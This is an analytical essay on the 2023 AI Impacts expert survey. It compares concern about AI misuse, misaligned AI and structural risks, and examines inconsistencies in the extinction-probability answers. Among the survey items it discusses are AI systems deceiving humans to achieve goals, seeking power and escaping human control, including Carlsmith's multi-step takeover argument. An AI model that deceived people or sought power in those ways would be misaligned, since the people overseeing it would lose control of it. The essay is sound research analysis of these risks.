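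Some respondents may well have had the third event in mind. Elsewhere in the survey, between 649 and 667 respondents judged how likely it was that at least some leading AI systems in 2043 would have each of eleven traits. One trait, according to thezvi's blog post *AI Impacts Survey*, was sometimes deceiving humans to achieve a goal when no human had intended the deception. Grace and colleagues report that the median answer was "even chance" or higher for every trait except taking actions to attain power, so the typical respondent thought such deception at least as likely as not by 2043. This makes the misaligned reading of the manipulation scenario reasonable, though deceiving someone to complete a task is a much smaller feat than shifting the opinion of a whole country.

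Propaganda is still the most natural reading in a 2023 survey, because people already knew it well and AI made it cheaper to produce. But the 79% figure includes everyone who was concerned, whichever event they imagined.

### False information

The false-information scenario describes a capability but doesn't mention anyone using it. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reported concern that AI "could be used for" disseminating false information, a rewording that makes the scenario sound more like misuse than the original does.

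The scenario includes deliberate deceit. Its example is deepfakes, and a person who makes a fake video of a politician usually knows it is fake. But most of the people who then share it may believe it. A student may also copy a fact invented by a chatbot into an essay and post it online without meaning to deceive anyone. AI has made false information easier to spread in all of these cases.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* lists "disinformation & influence" and "loss of consensus reality" as separate risks. Disinformation normally means deliberate falsehood, but a society can lose its shared sense of what is true through careless sharing and general distrust, without anyone intending it. When the experts chose their three top concerns from 24 risks, 22.1% chose disinformation and influence and 21.6% chose loss of consensus reality.

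Which kind of misuse concerned the most raters depends on how they read the scenarios about false information and manipulation of public opinion. False information concerned 86% of raters, and authoritarian control concerned 73%. Deliberate false information therefore concerned at least as many raters as authoritarian control only if at least 85% of those concerned about false information had deceit at least partly in mind. That is quite possible, since the example suggests deceit and a rater could worry about both deceit and careless sharing. For manipulation of public opinion, which concerned 79% of raters, the required share is 92%. If the shares thinking of deliberate deceit or manipulation were both lower than this, the most common concern about misuse was authoritarian control or dangerous groups.

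### Bias

In the bias scenario, a system "learns to discriminate", for instance in hiring. A system trained on past hiring decisions that favoured men will favour men too, even if the employer only wanted good staff. An employer could also choose a biased system on purpose, to discriminate without appearing to, and that would be misuse. But "learns" suggests that the discrimination comes from the training data and not from the employer's wishes, so the scenario is closer to an accident.

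It is arguably misaligned AI, because the employer asked for candidates who resemble past hires and got them, which is Russell's problem on a small scale. Grace and colleagues also connect bias to misalignment, writing that AI reasoning nobody can interpret may lead to outcomes ranging from unjust bias to capable systems that pursue harm and hide it. In a question about AI safety research, half of the respondents saw an extra example about reducing bias, listed together with research on long-term existential risks. The extra example made no significant difference to how much priority they wanted society to give safety research (*p* = 0.56).

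Bias counts as misaligned AI only under a broad definition. A hiring system that repeats past bias doesn't plan or resist correction, and most people who worry about misaligned AI are thinking of much more capable systems.

### The comparison under different sortings

The table below compares the two categories under three sortings. The strict sorting uses only the clear cases. One broad sorting adds false information and manipulation to misuse, and the other adds manipulation and bias to misaligned AI. The averages for misaligned AI are ranges because some of the shares are not printed. As before, each missing share lies between a third and 71%, and if exactly six scenarios were above 50%, only one of the missing shares is.

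| Sorting | Misuse: concern shares | Average | Misaligned AI: concern shares | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 73%, 73% | 73% | Two scenarios, each at most 71% | 33% to 61% |
| Broad misuse | 86%, 79%, 73%, 73% | 78% | Two scenarios, each at most 71% | 33% to 61% |
| Broad misaligned AI | 73%, 73% | 73% | 79%, and three scenarios, each at most 71% | 45% to 63% |

The claim that misuse drew the widest concern is fully true only under the broad definition of misuse, which includes all of the top four scenarios. Under the strict sorting, the top two scenarios are neither misuse nor misaligned AI. If manipulation counts as misaligned AI, a misaligned-AI scenario, at 79%, ranks above both clear cases of misuse.

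Authoritarian control and dangerous groups each drew wider concern than either scenario about AI with the wrong goals, however readers sort the hard cases. These two misuse scenarios also ranked higher for extreme concern, at third and fifth, while the wrong-goals scenarios ranked seventh and tenth. At least one of the wrong-goals scenarios did not concern more than half of respondents, so the gap in concern share is at least 23 points for that scenario, and probably for the other too. The average for misuse is also higher in every row of the table, but that average depends on which scenarios the team happened to include.

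Misuse has a less clear lead over structural risk. Inequality, an economic side effect of AI, is also among the top five, and researchers were about as widely concerned about it as about dictators and terrorists using AI. The other structural scenarios drew much less concern, with lost economic power at 47% and loss of meaning having the smallest share of extreme concern. The average for all four structural scenarios is between 46% and 60%, which is within the possible range for the two wrong-goals scenarios. The printed figures therefore can't show whether structural risk or misaligned AI drew wider concern on average.

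### Being concerned about at least one scenario

Misaligned AI appears in two separate scenarios. The share of researchers concerned about either scenario alone doesn't measure how many were worried about misaligned AI in some form, because a researcher might be concerned about one and not the other. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* makes a similar distinction. In one of its scenarios, AI goes very quickly from human level to far beyond it, and one or a few systems act on untested goals. In another, training selects systems that appear good at a task but may have other goals, such as seeking power. Someone who finds the sudden leap implausible can still worry about systems that seek power.

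The share of raters concerned about at least one of two scenarios is:

share concerned about at least one = share for scenario 1 + share for scenario 2 − share concerned about both

Suppose 50% of respondents were concerned about the catastrophe and 40% about the reduced human role in decisions. These figures are invented but possible. The share concerned about at least one scenario could then be anywhere from 50%, if everyone in the smaller group was also in the larger one, to 90%, if no one was concerned about both. If the two ratings were unrelated, 20% would be concerned about both and 70% about at least one. People who worry about wrong goals in one scenario probably tend to worry about them in the other, so the share concerned about at least one would most likely be between 50% and 70%.

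Comparing that figure with the 73% for a single misuse scenario would be unfair, because misuse also has more than one scenario. At least 73% of raters were concerned about authoritarian control, dangerous groups or both, and the share would be 93% if the two ratings were unrelated. Under the broad definition of misuse, at least 86% were concerned about one or more of the four scenarios. Misaligned AI is very unlikely to match that. Even if its two scenarios had their highest possible shares, 71% and 50%, the combined share would be 85.5% if the ratings were unrelated, and lower if the same people tended to worry about both. Misuse very probably leads under the strict definition too, but the printed shares aren't enough to prove it. The exact figures would have to be calculated from the anonymised answers.

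Splitting a risk into two options distorts the results more when respondents can choose only a limited number. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the most common top concern was weapons and cyberattacks, chosen by 26.8% of the experts. Between 22.1% and 43.7% chose disinformation, loss of consensus reality or both. If these two had been a single option, it might well have come first, unless more than about three quarters of the experts who chose one also chose the other. The 2023 survey didn't limit choices this way, so a second scenario about wrong goals didn't draw responses away from the first.

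The two wrong-goals scenarios may not cover all concern about misaligned AI. Although thezvi accepts that together they "cover a lot of ground", he would describe the central events differently. He also thinks "other" should probably have been the biggest concern because the list leaves out so much.

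## The two extinction questions: loss of control and any AI cause

In 2023, the median researcher who answered the loss-of-control question gave a 10% probability that human inability to control AI will cause extinction or something comparably bad. The median among those who answered about any AI cause was 5%. The loss-of-control median looks too high relative to the other, because losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction. It is also surprising because misaligned AI drew less concern than misuse in the scenario ratings. Different people answered the two questions, and the gap between their answers is smaller than the medians suggest, but it is probably too large to be due to chance.

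### Three wordings and their results

Each respondent saw one of three questions, chosen at random, near the end of the survey. All three asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". They differed in the cause or the time limit:

- Any cause: "future AI advances" bring about this outcome.
- Loss of control: "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" brings it about.
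- Any cause within a century: "future AI advances" bring it about "within the next 100 years".

The team discarded only two answers, which were below 0 or above 100. The first two questions also appeared in the 2022 survey. The table combines the statistics from Grace and colleagues' preprint with the shares from their journal article.

| Question | Year | Answers | Mean | Standard deviation (points) | Median | Interquartile range (points) | Gave 10% or more |
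|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any cause | 2023 | 1,321 | 16.2% | 23.0 | 5% | 19 | 47% |
| Loss of control | 2023 | 661 | 19.4% | 26.0 | 10% | 29 | 51% |
| Any cause within 100 years | 2023 | 655 | 14.4% | 22.2 | 5% | 19.9 | 41% |
| Any cause | 2022 | 149 | 15.7% | 22.1 | 5% | 19 | – |
| Loss of control | 2022 | 162 | 20.5% | 26.2 | 10% | 29 | – |

The standard deviation measures how widely the answers spread around the mean, and the interquartile range is the width of the middle half of the answers. The means are about two to three times the medians because a minority of respondents gave very high probabilities, which raise a mean but hardly affect a median.

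Grace and colleagues describe the respondents in the last column as giving a probability "greater than 10%" in their text, but "10% or higher" in their chart label. The chart must be right, because if 51% of the loss-of-control group had answered more than 10%, the group's median answer would also have been more than 10%, and it was 10%.

### What "disempowerment" adds to extinction

Extinction means that nobody is left alive, whereas disempowerment means that people survive but lose their power over what happens to them. For example, AI systems might run every government and army, and people might have no way to take power back. The phrase "similarly permanent and severe" excludes a disaster from which humanity recovers after fifty years. Respondents had to decide for themselves whether a comfortable life under such systems would be as severe as extinction.

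Each answer is therefore an upper limit on the probability the person gives to extinction alone. Someone who answered 10% might put extinction at 9% and disempowerment at 1%, or the other way round, and the survey doesn't separate the two. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the headlines in January 2024 were all variations on a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. Those headlines overstated what respondents had said about extinction by leaving out disempowerment, and they omitted the higher median from the question about loss of control.

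### Why the answers are puzzling

Extinction through loss of control is part of extinction through any AI cause. If "extinction" stands for the whole outcome, including disempowerment, then:

probability from any AI cause = probability through loss of control + probability through AI in other ways

The last term covers cases such as a war fought with AI weapons that stay under human command, or a virus that a terrorist group engineers with AI. It can be zero but not negative, so a researcher who gives loss of control a higher probability than the total is being inconsistent. A researcher who puts loss of control at 6% and the other ways at 4% has to put the total at 10%.

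The survey doesn't show that any particular respondent broke this rule, because nobody answered both questions. A researcher who gave 10% for loss of control might have given 30% for any cause. But respondents were assigned to the questions at random, so the two groups should differ only by chance. If everyone had coherent views and read the questions literally, the mean, the median and the share of answers at 10% or more should have been no higher in the loss-of-control group than in the any-cause group. All three were higher. Unless this was chance, some respondents would have given a higher number for the loss-of-control question than for the any-cause question.

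It is unclear how many people would have answered the two questions differently. The 2023 means differ by 3.2 points, which could happen if everyone answered about 3 points higher on one question, or if about 3% of people jumped from 0% to 100% and everyone else gave the same answer to both.

The hundred-year question is also narrower than the any-cause question, which has no time limit. Here the answers were consistent with that. The medians were equal, and the hundred-year question had a lower mean and a smaller share of respondents giving a probability of 10% or more.

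It is tempting to divide one median by the other to find how much of the total risk researchers attribute to loss of control. The result is 10 ÷ 5, or 200%, which is impossible for a share. Dividing the means gives 120%. Even a result below 100% would be unreliable, as three imaginary researchers show:

| Researcher | Any cause | Loss of control | Loss of control as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
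| A | 1% | 1% | 100% |
| B | 5% | 1% | 20% |
| C | 40% | 30% | 75% |
| Median of the column | 5% | 1% | 75% |

Dividing the medians of the first two columns gives 20%, although two of the three researchers attribute most of the risk to loss of control. Finding the actual share requires asking the same people for the total risk and the risk from each cause. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) comes closer to this design, though its subjects were 241 language models. Each model answered the any-cause question and chose the most likely primary cause from four options, one of which was loss of control. The most likely cause can still account for well under half of the total risk, and a language model's answer depends on what people have already written about AI risk, possibly including reports of the 2023 survey.

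### Why the doubled median overstates the gap

People tend to give round numbers when asked for a probability. thezvi points out that almost nobody answers 7%, so the median tends to be either 5% or 10%. It was 5% in the any-cause group, where just under half (47%) answered 10% or more, and 10% in the loss-of-control group, where just over half (51%) did.

Either median would have changed if a small number of people had answered differently. The preprint gives a more precise figure of 51.4%, or about 340 of 661 people, for the share who answered 10% or more on loss of control. If ten of them had answered 5% instead of 10%, the median would have fallen below 10%. In the any-cause group of 1,321, the median would have risen to 10% if about 40 more people had answered 10% or more. Medians were 10% for respondents who had studied in Asia as undergraduates and 5% for those who had studied in North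 America or Europe. thezvi thinks the "real" median is nearer 8%, which is a rough judgement but describes the typical answer better than either published figure.

The difference between the shares is about 4 percentage points. Its 95% margin of error is 4.7 points, so on this measure alone it could be due to chance.

The interquartile range was 29 points wide for loss of control, which would fit quartiles at 1% and 30%, and 19 points wide for any AI cause, which would fit quartiles at 1% and 20%. Grace and colleagues don't print the quartiles, so these are guesses based on people's liking for round numbers. If they are right, the two groups differed mainly at the high end, where the most worried quarter answered 30% or more for loss of control and 20% or more for any cause.

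Asking people to choose a range would avoid some of this false precision. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a Harvard University event where the audience answered an adapted version of the any-cause question this way. Before the event, the median answer was 40% to 60%, and the mean was about 50%. These people had chosen to attend a talk on the subject and answered more than two years after the survey, so their much higher estimates are weak evidence of what AI researchers thought in 2023.

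### The gap in means

Means use every answer and do not jump between round numbers, so they give a better measure of the gap. Grace and colleagues publish the standard deviations needed to test it, though the calculation here is not theirs. For two separate groups, the standard error of the difference is:

standard error = √(*s*₁² / *n*₁ + *s*₂² / *n*₂)

Here *s* is a group's standard deviation and *n* is its number of answers. For 2023:

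√(26.0² / 661 + 23.0² / 1,321) = √(1.02 + 0.40) = 1.2 points

The means differ by 3.2 points (19.4 − 16.2), with a standard error of 1.2 and a 95% confidence interval of 0.9 to 5.5 points. If the wording made no difference, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur in fewer than one in a hundred surveys.

In 2022 the gap was larger, at 4.8 points, but the groups were much smaller and the standard error was 2.7. That result alone is weak evidence, because its 95% range runs from −0.6 to 10.2 points. Weighting the two years by precision gives a combined gap of about 3.5 points, with a standard error of 1.1. Some researchers may have taken part in both years, but this can hardly affect the combined result because the 2023 sample was so much larger.

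The mean loss-of-control answer was about a fifth higher than the mean any-cause answer, not twice as high. But the 3.2-point difference understates how much there is to explain. If the loss-of-control group had answered coherently, its mean should have been below 16.2% by the probability it gave to AI causing extinction in other ways. If researchers attribute a third of the total risk to those other ways, the loss-of-control mean should have been 10.8%, and the difference to explain is 8.6 points.

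By the same method, the hundred-year mean was 1.8 points below the any-cause mean, with a standard error of 1.1. The time limit may have lowered the answers slightly, but the difference is too small relative to its standard error to be sure.

### Chance, imagination and a conditional reading

If the gap were only chance, it would go in the other direction about half the time, but it had the same direction and roughly similar size in both years. The anonymised data would allow a further check, because respondents gave a probability for "extremely bad" outcomes of HLMI before they saw any of the extinction questions. If the loss-of-control group happened to include more pessimists, its answers to that earlier question should be higher too. If they aren't, the wording is the more likely cause.

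thezvi asks whether the result is a conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging two things together to be more likely than one of them alone. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described it in *Extensional versus intuitive reasoning* (1983). In one of their experiments, one group estimated the chance of a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than a thousand people. Another group estimated the chance of an earthquake in California that would cause such a flood. The second group gave the higher estimates, although every flood of that kind would also count for the first group. An earthquake gives people a story of how the flood might happen, and the story makes it seem likelier.

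The parallel with the extinction questions is close, since different people answered each version and one version added a cause. "Future AI advances" is vague, and a respondent may have had trouble picturing how they would lead to extinction. "Human inability to control" AI describes a way it could happen. It also brings to mind the disempowerment half of the outcome, because people who can never again control advanced AI are arguably already disempowered.

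Tversky and Derek Koehler developed a broader account, support theory, in 1994. It holds that people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves, and that they find more support for an event when its description spells out the ways it could happen. Their estimates for several specific causes can therefore add up to more than their estimate for the whole event. The flood experiment produced a more extreme result, in which the estimate for a single cause exceeded the estimate for the whole event.

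If this explanation is right, naming other causes should also raise the answers. A question about extinction through AI-engineered viruses, for example, should also have produced answers that were high for only one part of the total risk. The effect should shrink when the same person sees both questions side by side, because the contradiction is then easy to notice. The hundred-year question also fits this explanation, since it narrows the event without describing how it would happen, and the answers did not rise.

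Even if the explanation is correct, it doesn't show which answer is closer to what researchers would conclude after some thought. thezvi allows that mentioning loss of control may bias people, or may remind them of a danger they had not been thinking about. If it reminds them, the any-cause answers were too low, because some respondents overlooked one of the main ways AI could cause extinction.

A third possibility is that some respondents read the question as conditional. They may have taken it for granted that humans would be unable to control AI and estimated only how likely extinction would be in that case. The two readings are related as follows:

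probability of extinction through loss of control = probability that humans lose control × probability that this causes extinction if it happens

A researcher might put the chance of losing control at 20% and the chance of extinction in that event at 25%. The answer to the question as literally worded is then 0.20 × 0.25, or 5%. If the researcher answers 25% instead, the answer is coherent, but it is the chance of extinction if control is lost.

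Only a minority of respondents would have to read the question this way to produce the survey's mean of 19.4%. For example, if literal readers averaged 11% and conditional readers averaged 45%, about one quarter of respondents would have to be conditional readers to produce that mean. Both averages are invented for illustration.

If respondents instead read the loss-of-control question conditionally, the gap should remain when the same people see both questions, because they would have no contradiction to notice. It should disappear if the survey first asks how likely humans are to lose control and then how likely extinction would be if they did. Conditional readings should also add a group of high answers, which fits the wider spread of answers to the loss-of-control question. But that evidence is weak, because the standard deviation would also grow if a more vivid question raised everyone's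 answer by the same proportion.

The published figures don't distinguish between the last two explanations, and both may be partly right. The imagination explanation has better support, because experiments have produced the same pattern with separate groups of people. The only support so far for the conditional reading is that the question's wording allows it.

### The question about HLMI's long-run impact

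A second, larger inconsistency involves the general question, in which every respondent divided 100% among five long-run outcomes of HLMI. The 2,704 answers in 2023 gave "extremely bad" outcomes a median probability of 5% and a mean of 9%. Grace and colleagues report that 58% of respondents gave these outcomes at least 5%, and 38% at least 10%. One in ten gave them at least 25%.

In the survey, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of that group still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. Of the respondents who thought bad outcomes were more likely, 59% gave extremely good outcomes at least a 5% chance.

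Extinction is one kind of extremely bad outcome, so it should not be rated more probable than the whole category. The general question also assumes HLMI, while the extinction questions do not. This should raise the general answers, because extinction from AI is presumably more likely if HLMI exists. Yet the mean for extremely bad outcomes was 7.2 points below the any-cause mean, more than twice the gap between any cause and loss of control. This time the same people gave both answers, so some of them must have contradicted themselves, unless they saw permanent disempowerment as less than extremely bad.

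Support theory offers one reason. In its simplest form, the judged probability of an outcome is:

support for the outcome / (support for the outcome + support for the alternatives)

Suppose a respondent finds 1 unit of support for extinction. An extinction question doesn't name the alternatives, and the respondent finds 5 units of support for "anything else", so they answer 1/6, or 17%. The general question lists four other outcomes, including rapid growth in human flourishing. Seeing these, the respondent might find 10 units of support for the alternatives and answer 1/11, or 9%.

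Those numbers are chosen to match the 2023 results, and they fit the 2022 results much less well. In 2022 the mean for extremely bad outcomes was 14%, less than 2 points below the any-cause mean, although respondents had the same five outcomes to choose from. By 2023 the mean for extremely bad outcomes had fallen by about 5 points, and the share giving them at least 10% had fallen from 48% to 38%, while the any-cause mean had hardly changed. Only 149 people answered the any-cause question in 2022, which makes that comparison imprecise, but the list of alternatives can't be the whole explanation.

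Grace and colleagues suggest that respondents may have answered the general question and the extinction questions similarly because most of the extremely bad outcomes they imagined were extinction or disempowerment. The medians support this better than the means. thezvi calls the figures a direct contradiction and would summarise them as a median of 5% to 10% and a mean of 9% to 19%, depending on the wording. That summary is more accurate than any single figure, because the survey doesn't show which wording best measures researchers' views.

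### Whether the researchers overstated a small probability

Another weakness of all these questions is that people who rarely estimate small probabilities may type 5% to mean "unlikely but possible", even if they would choose a far smaller number after comparing the event with other rare ones. The most extreme case is the study of college graduates described earlier, *Forecasting existential risks* (2023) by Ezra Karger and colleagues, in which estimates were nearly a million times lower when participants saw example odds. A full millionfold drop would turn 5%, or 1 in 20, into 1 in 20 million.

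None of the extinction questions came with example odds. If examples had lowered AI researchers' answers by even a hundredth of the factor by which they lowered the graduates' answers, the medians would have been far below 5%. This would not explain why loss of control had the higher answers, since all three questions lacked examples. But it would make the answers a poor guide to the size of the risk, or even to what researchers would estimate after seeing the odds of other rare events.

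Grace and colleagues reply by pointing to their respondents' training. They add that respondents who had thought more about AI's risks, and so had more practice reasoning about unlikely events, gave higher probabilities to extremely bad outcomes. If practice lowered estimates, these respondents should have given lower probabilities.

The evidence for this pattern is weaker than it looks because two tables in the article contradict each other. In one, 71% of respondents who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave extremely bad outcomes a probability above 10%, compared with 34% of those who had thought little about them. The other gives a median of 5% for both groups, but if 71% of a group answered above 10%, its median must also be above 10%.

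The 71% also doesn't fit the overall results. The two groups had 1,113 and 621 members, so at the reported percentages, about 1,000 of these 1,734 people gave more than 10%. Among all 2,704 respondents, 38%, or about 1,030 people, gave 10% or more. Only about 30 of the remaining 970 respondents, or 3%, could then have given 10% or more. It is hard to believe that people who had thought a moderate amount about the subject were so much less worried than both of the other groups, so the 71% is very probably an error.

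The extinction questions are better evidence for the reply, though the difference is small. Respondents who had thought more about the subject gave a median of 9%, against 5% for those who had thought little. As Grace and colleagues acknowledge about the general question, people may think a lot about the subject because they are already worried. And someone can spend years thinking about what AI might do without getting any practice at telling a 5% chance from a 0.1% chance.

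In 2022, Karger and colleagues asked 88 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%, while the median for AI experts was 3%. Neither figure is directly comparable with the 5% for the hundred-year question, which also covered disempowerment and ran more than twenty years longer. The superforecasters may also have been less familiar with the arguments about AI, but their lower figures give some reason to suspect that the researchers' were too high. A future survey could test this by showing example odds to a random half of the researchers before they answer.

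## Why misuse scenarios drew wider concern than misaligned AI

Grace and colleagues didn't ask respondents for their reasons, so any explanation of why authoritarian control and engineered viruses drew wider concern than misaligned AI is a hypothesis. Misuse may have been easier to see in 2023, required fewer assumptions about future AI, or been worded more mildly in the questionnaire. Researchers who disagree about advanced AI may still agree about misuse, or respondents may have thought misaligned AI was the smaller problem. More than one of these explanations can be true, and respondents' answers to other questions help test them.

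### What people could already see in 2023

By October 2023 people had seen deepfakes but no misaligned-AI catastrophe. In May of that year a fake photograph of an explosion near the Pentagon spread on Twitter, and US share prices dipped for a few minutes. Tversky and Kahneman argued in 1973 that people judge an event to be more likely when examples come easily to mind, which would increase concern about deepfakes. But the raters may not have been mistaken, because deepfakes had already caused harm and a misaligned-AI catastrophe might not be possible.

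This explanation fits the top of the list but not the ratings for bias or engineered viruses. Biased AI was at least as visible as deepfakes. Reuters reported in 2018 that Amazon had abandoned a hiring tool that marked down women's CVs, and hiring is the example in the bias scenario. Yet bias ranked sixth by the share of raters who were extremely concerned, and its concern share was no higher than 71%. By contrast, nobody was known to have engineered a virus with AI's help by 2023, but 73% of raters were concerned about dangerous groups using AI to make such tools.

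The visibility of AI harms probably helped false information rank first, but it doesn't explain the order of the other scenarios well. Respondents may instead have worried more about familiar harms, whether or not AI had played a part in them. Terrorism and epidemics were already familiar, whereas most people know machines with goals of their own only from films. Familiarity explains the concern about viruses better than visibility does, but it explains the rating of bias no better, since discrimination is as familiar as any harm on the list.

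### How many things have to go wrong

A misaligned-AI catastrophe depends on several things that had not happened in 2023. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy, set them out in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), which Grace and colleagues cite as a prominent argument for extinction-level danger. Carlsmith considers AI systems that can make and carry out plans, understand what they would gain from power over people, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as persuasion or hacking. He divides the path to catastrophe by 2070 into six steps and roughly estimates the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones have happened. Multiplying the probabilities up to a given step gives the chance of reaching it.

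| Step, by 2070 | Probability given the earlier steps | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable to build | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that do but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
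| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

None of the steps in Carlsmith's argument is very unlikely on its own, but together they gave a total probability of about 5%. He had raised that total to more than 10% by May 2022, though the exact figures matter less here than how the probability shrinks with each added step.

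The false-information scenario needs only one technology, software that makes convincing fakes cheaply. It causes real harm if some people also want to deceive and others believe them. All three conditions were already met in 2023. Even a cautious researcher who gave each condition an independent 98% chance would put the chance of all three at about 94%.

The comparison slightly understates the risk from misaligned AI, because the survey's scenario requires only "a catastrophe", not the permanent defeat of humanity. Most people would call a trillion dollars of damage a catastrophe, so the relevant figure in Carlsmith's chain is the 14% for damage on that scale, not the 5% for permanent defeat. An AI system could also cause a catastrophe without seeking power, as a large enough version of Russell's irrigation system might. However, the period the raters considered ends 17 years before Carlsmith's,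 which leaves less time for a catastrophe to happen.

Many researchers seem to have accepted that AI would do things nobody planned but were less sure that it would seek power. Of the eleven traits that leading AI systems might have in 2043, respondents judged "take actions to attain power" the least likely, with a median answer below 40%. Grace and colleagues call this trait arguably the most sinister of the eleven, because arguments like Carlsmith's depend on it. They report in the preprint that 82% of respondents thought it likely or very likely that some systems would find unexpected ways to achieve goals, and 69% thought the same about systems frequently surprising people.

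Respondents also didn't expect people to understand AI well enough to notice such behaviour easily. Of the 912 who answered a question about typical leading systems in 2028, 61% thought it unlikely or very unlikely that users would be able to know the true reasons for a system's choices. This makes Carlsmith's third step more plausible, since a system with hidden faults can look attractive to use.

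The power-seeking answer needs careful interpretation. The median probability was below 40%, which can still be serious, and respondents disagreed widely. The trait covers both systems that seek power against their users' wishes and systems that seek it because a user asked. The question was about 2043, ten years before the end of the period that the scenario raters considered and four years before the date by which the pooled forecast gave HLMI a 50% chance. At most some of the people who judged the traits also rated the scenarios.

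Engineered viruses count against this explanation, as they did against visibility. To make one with AI, a terrorist group has to want such a weapon, get knowledge from AI that it could not get elsewhere, and do difficult laboratory work without anyone stopping it. That involves more steps than the deepfake scenario, though many of them concern what people might do rather than what AI might become. The extinction answers also count against the explanation. If the number of steps had led researchers to dismiss misaligned AI, they would hardly have given loss of control a median of 10%, about twice Carlsmith's original total. The extra steps are a good reason to think a catastrophe from misaligned AI unlikely in the next thirty years, but researchers evidently didn't think it negligible in the long run.

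### Mild and severe wording

The scenario "AI makes it easy to spread false information" describes something AI can do and leaves the rater to imagine the harm. "A powerful AI system has its goals not set right, causing a catastrophe" includes the harm, so a rater who thinks wrongly set goals are common but seldom disastrous has a reason to rate it lower. The order of concern might well be different if the wording were more equal, as in "AI makes it easy to build systems with goals nobody intended" and "false information made with AI causes a civil war".

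Two of the survey's scenarios about who gains economically from AI suggest that a scenario's severity affects how much concern it draws. In the milder one, AI worsens inequality, and 71% of respondents were concerned about it. In the more severe one, near-full automation leaves most people economically powerless, and 47% were concerned. The gap is 24 points, although anyone who expects the severe outcome should also expect the mild one. The comparison doesn't isolate severity, because the severe scenario also requires near-full automation.

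Grace and colleagues make a similar suggestion about public opinion polls on AI and jobs, where outcomes milder than those in their survey tended to draw wider concern. The pattern is not consistent, though, since one poll they cite found more concern about "mass unemployment" than another found about the milder "replacement of jobs".

The other scenario about wrong goals fits the explanation poorly. It mentions only a smaller role for humans in making decisions, not a catastrophe, but it came tenth by extreme share, three places below the scenario that does mention one. Mild wording makes a scenario likelier but less severe, so it should raise the ratings of people who judge by likelihood and lower the ratings of people who judge by severity. That may also be why people spending less time with other humans, a mild scenario that had arguably begun by 2023, came only eighth.

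Wording therefore plausibly explains part of the gap between false information and the catastrophe. It explains less of the gap between the catastrophe and authoritarian control, because a ruler controlling a population is already a harm, not just a capability. This is the easiest of the hypotheses to test, because the team could give mild and severe versions of each scenario to random groups of respondents, as it did with the extinction questions.

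### Agreement among people who disagree about advanced AI

A larger share of researchers will be concerned about a scenario that looks worrying on almost any view of AI's future than about one that looks worrying on only some views, even if the people who hold those views are very worried.

Suppose that 40% of raters expect extremely capable AI before 2053 and 60% don't. Suppose also that false information concerns 90% of those who expect it and 83% of those who don't, while the misaligned-AI catastrophe concerns 75% and 25%. The totals are:

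False information: 0.40 × 90% + 0.60 × 83% = 86%

Catastrophe: 0.40 × 75% + 0.60 × 25% = 45%

Only the 86% comes from the survey. The example shows that a 41-point gap can arise mainly because researchers disagree about how capable AI will become, even if three quarters of those who expect extremely capable AI are concerned about the catastrophe.

Researchers disagreed about advanced AI. One question presented the argument that AI systems doing nearly all research could, within five years, speed up technological progress more than tenfold. AI Impacts reports that, of 299 respondents, 29% thought the argument likely or quite likely to be broadly correct, 24% gave it about an even chance, and 47% thought it unlikely or quite unlikely. Researchers could worry about deepfakes whatever they thought of this argument. They also disagreed about which pace of AI progress over the next five years would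 make them most optimistic for humanity, with 35% choosing a slower pace than the current one and 38% a faster one.

The "pause letter" shows how this kind of agreement can work. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter calling on AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter warned about propaganda and lost jobs as well as loss of control over civilisation. Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, two students at MIT, then interviewed some of its early signatories for *Why They're Worried* (2023). Relatively few interviewees had signed because they saw AI as a looming threat to humanity's survival. Many were more worried about how fast companies were racing to release new systems.

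The interviews show that people with different views of AI can support the same warning, but not that such agreement produced the survey's ratings. The signatories were self-selected, many were not the kind of researcher that ESPAI surveys, and the two students interviewed only a small number of them.

If it did, the answers for misaligned AI should be more divided than those for misuse, with many raters choosing "extreme concern" and many choosing "no concern". Grace and colleagues chart those proportions but don't print the figures or say which respondents gave which answers. People disagree politically about inequality, yet it still concerned 71% of raters. That result fits the hypothesis poorly, because it shows that disagreement about a subject doesn't always keep the share of concerned raters low.

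### Whether researchers thought misaligned AI was the smaller problem

The simplest explanation is that fewer researchers were concerned about misaligned AI because they thought it mattered less. The low median for power-seeking supports this. Respondents' views of people's concerns about future AI risks also support it at first sight, since 55% attributed those concerns largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research. The figure was slightly higher in 2022, at 59%.

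But the question doesn't specify which concerns or whose. One respondent may have had newspaper stories about robot uprisings in mind, and another, fears about jobs. Grace and colleagues suggest that the answers may reflect a view that the general public misunderstands AI. A researcher can hold that view and still have well-informed worries about misaligned AI.

Their answers about Stuart Russell's argument suggest that few researchers dismissed the alignment problem. According to AI Impacts, only 5% said it was not a real problem and 9% said it was not an important one. Another 32% called it moderately important, and 54% called it at least very important. They also rated it more important, urgent and difficult than respondents had in 2016, but generally didn't think it more valuable to work on now than other problems in AI.

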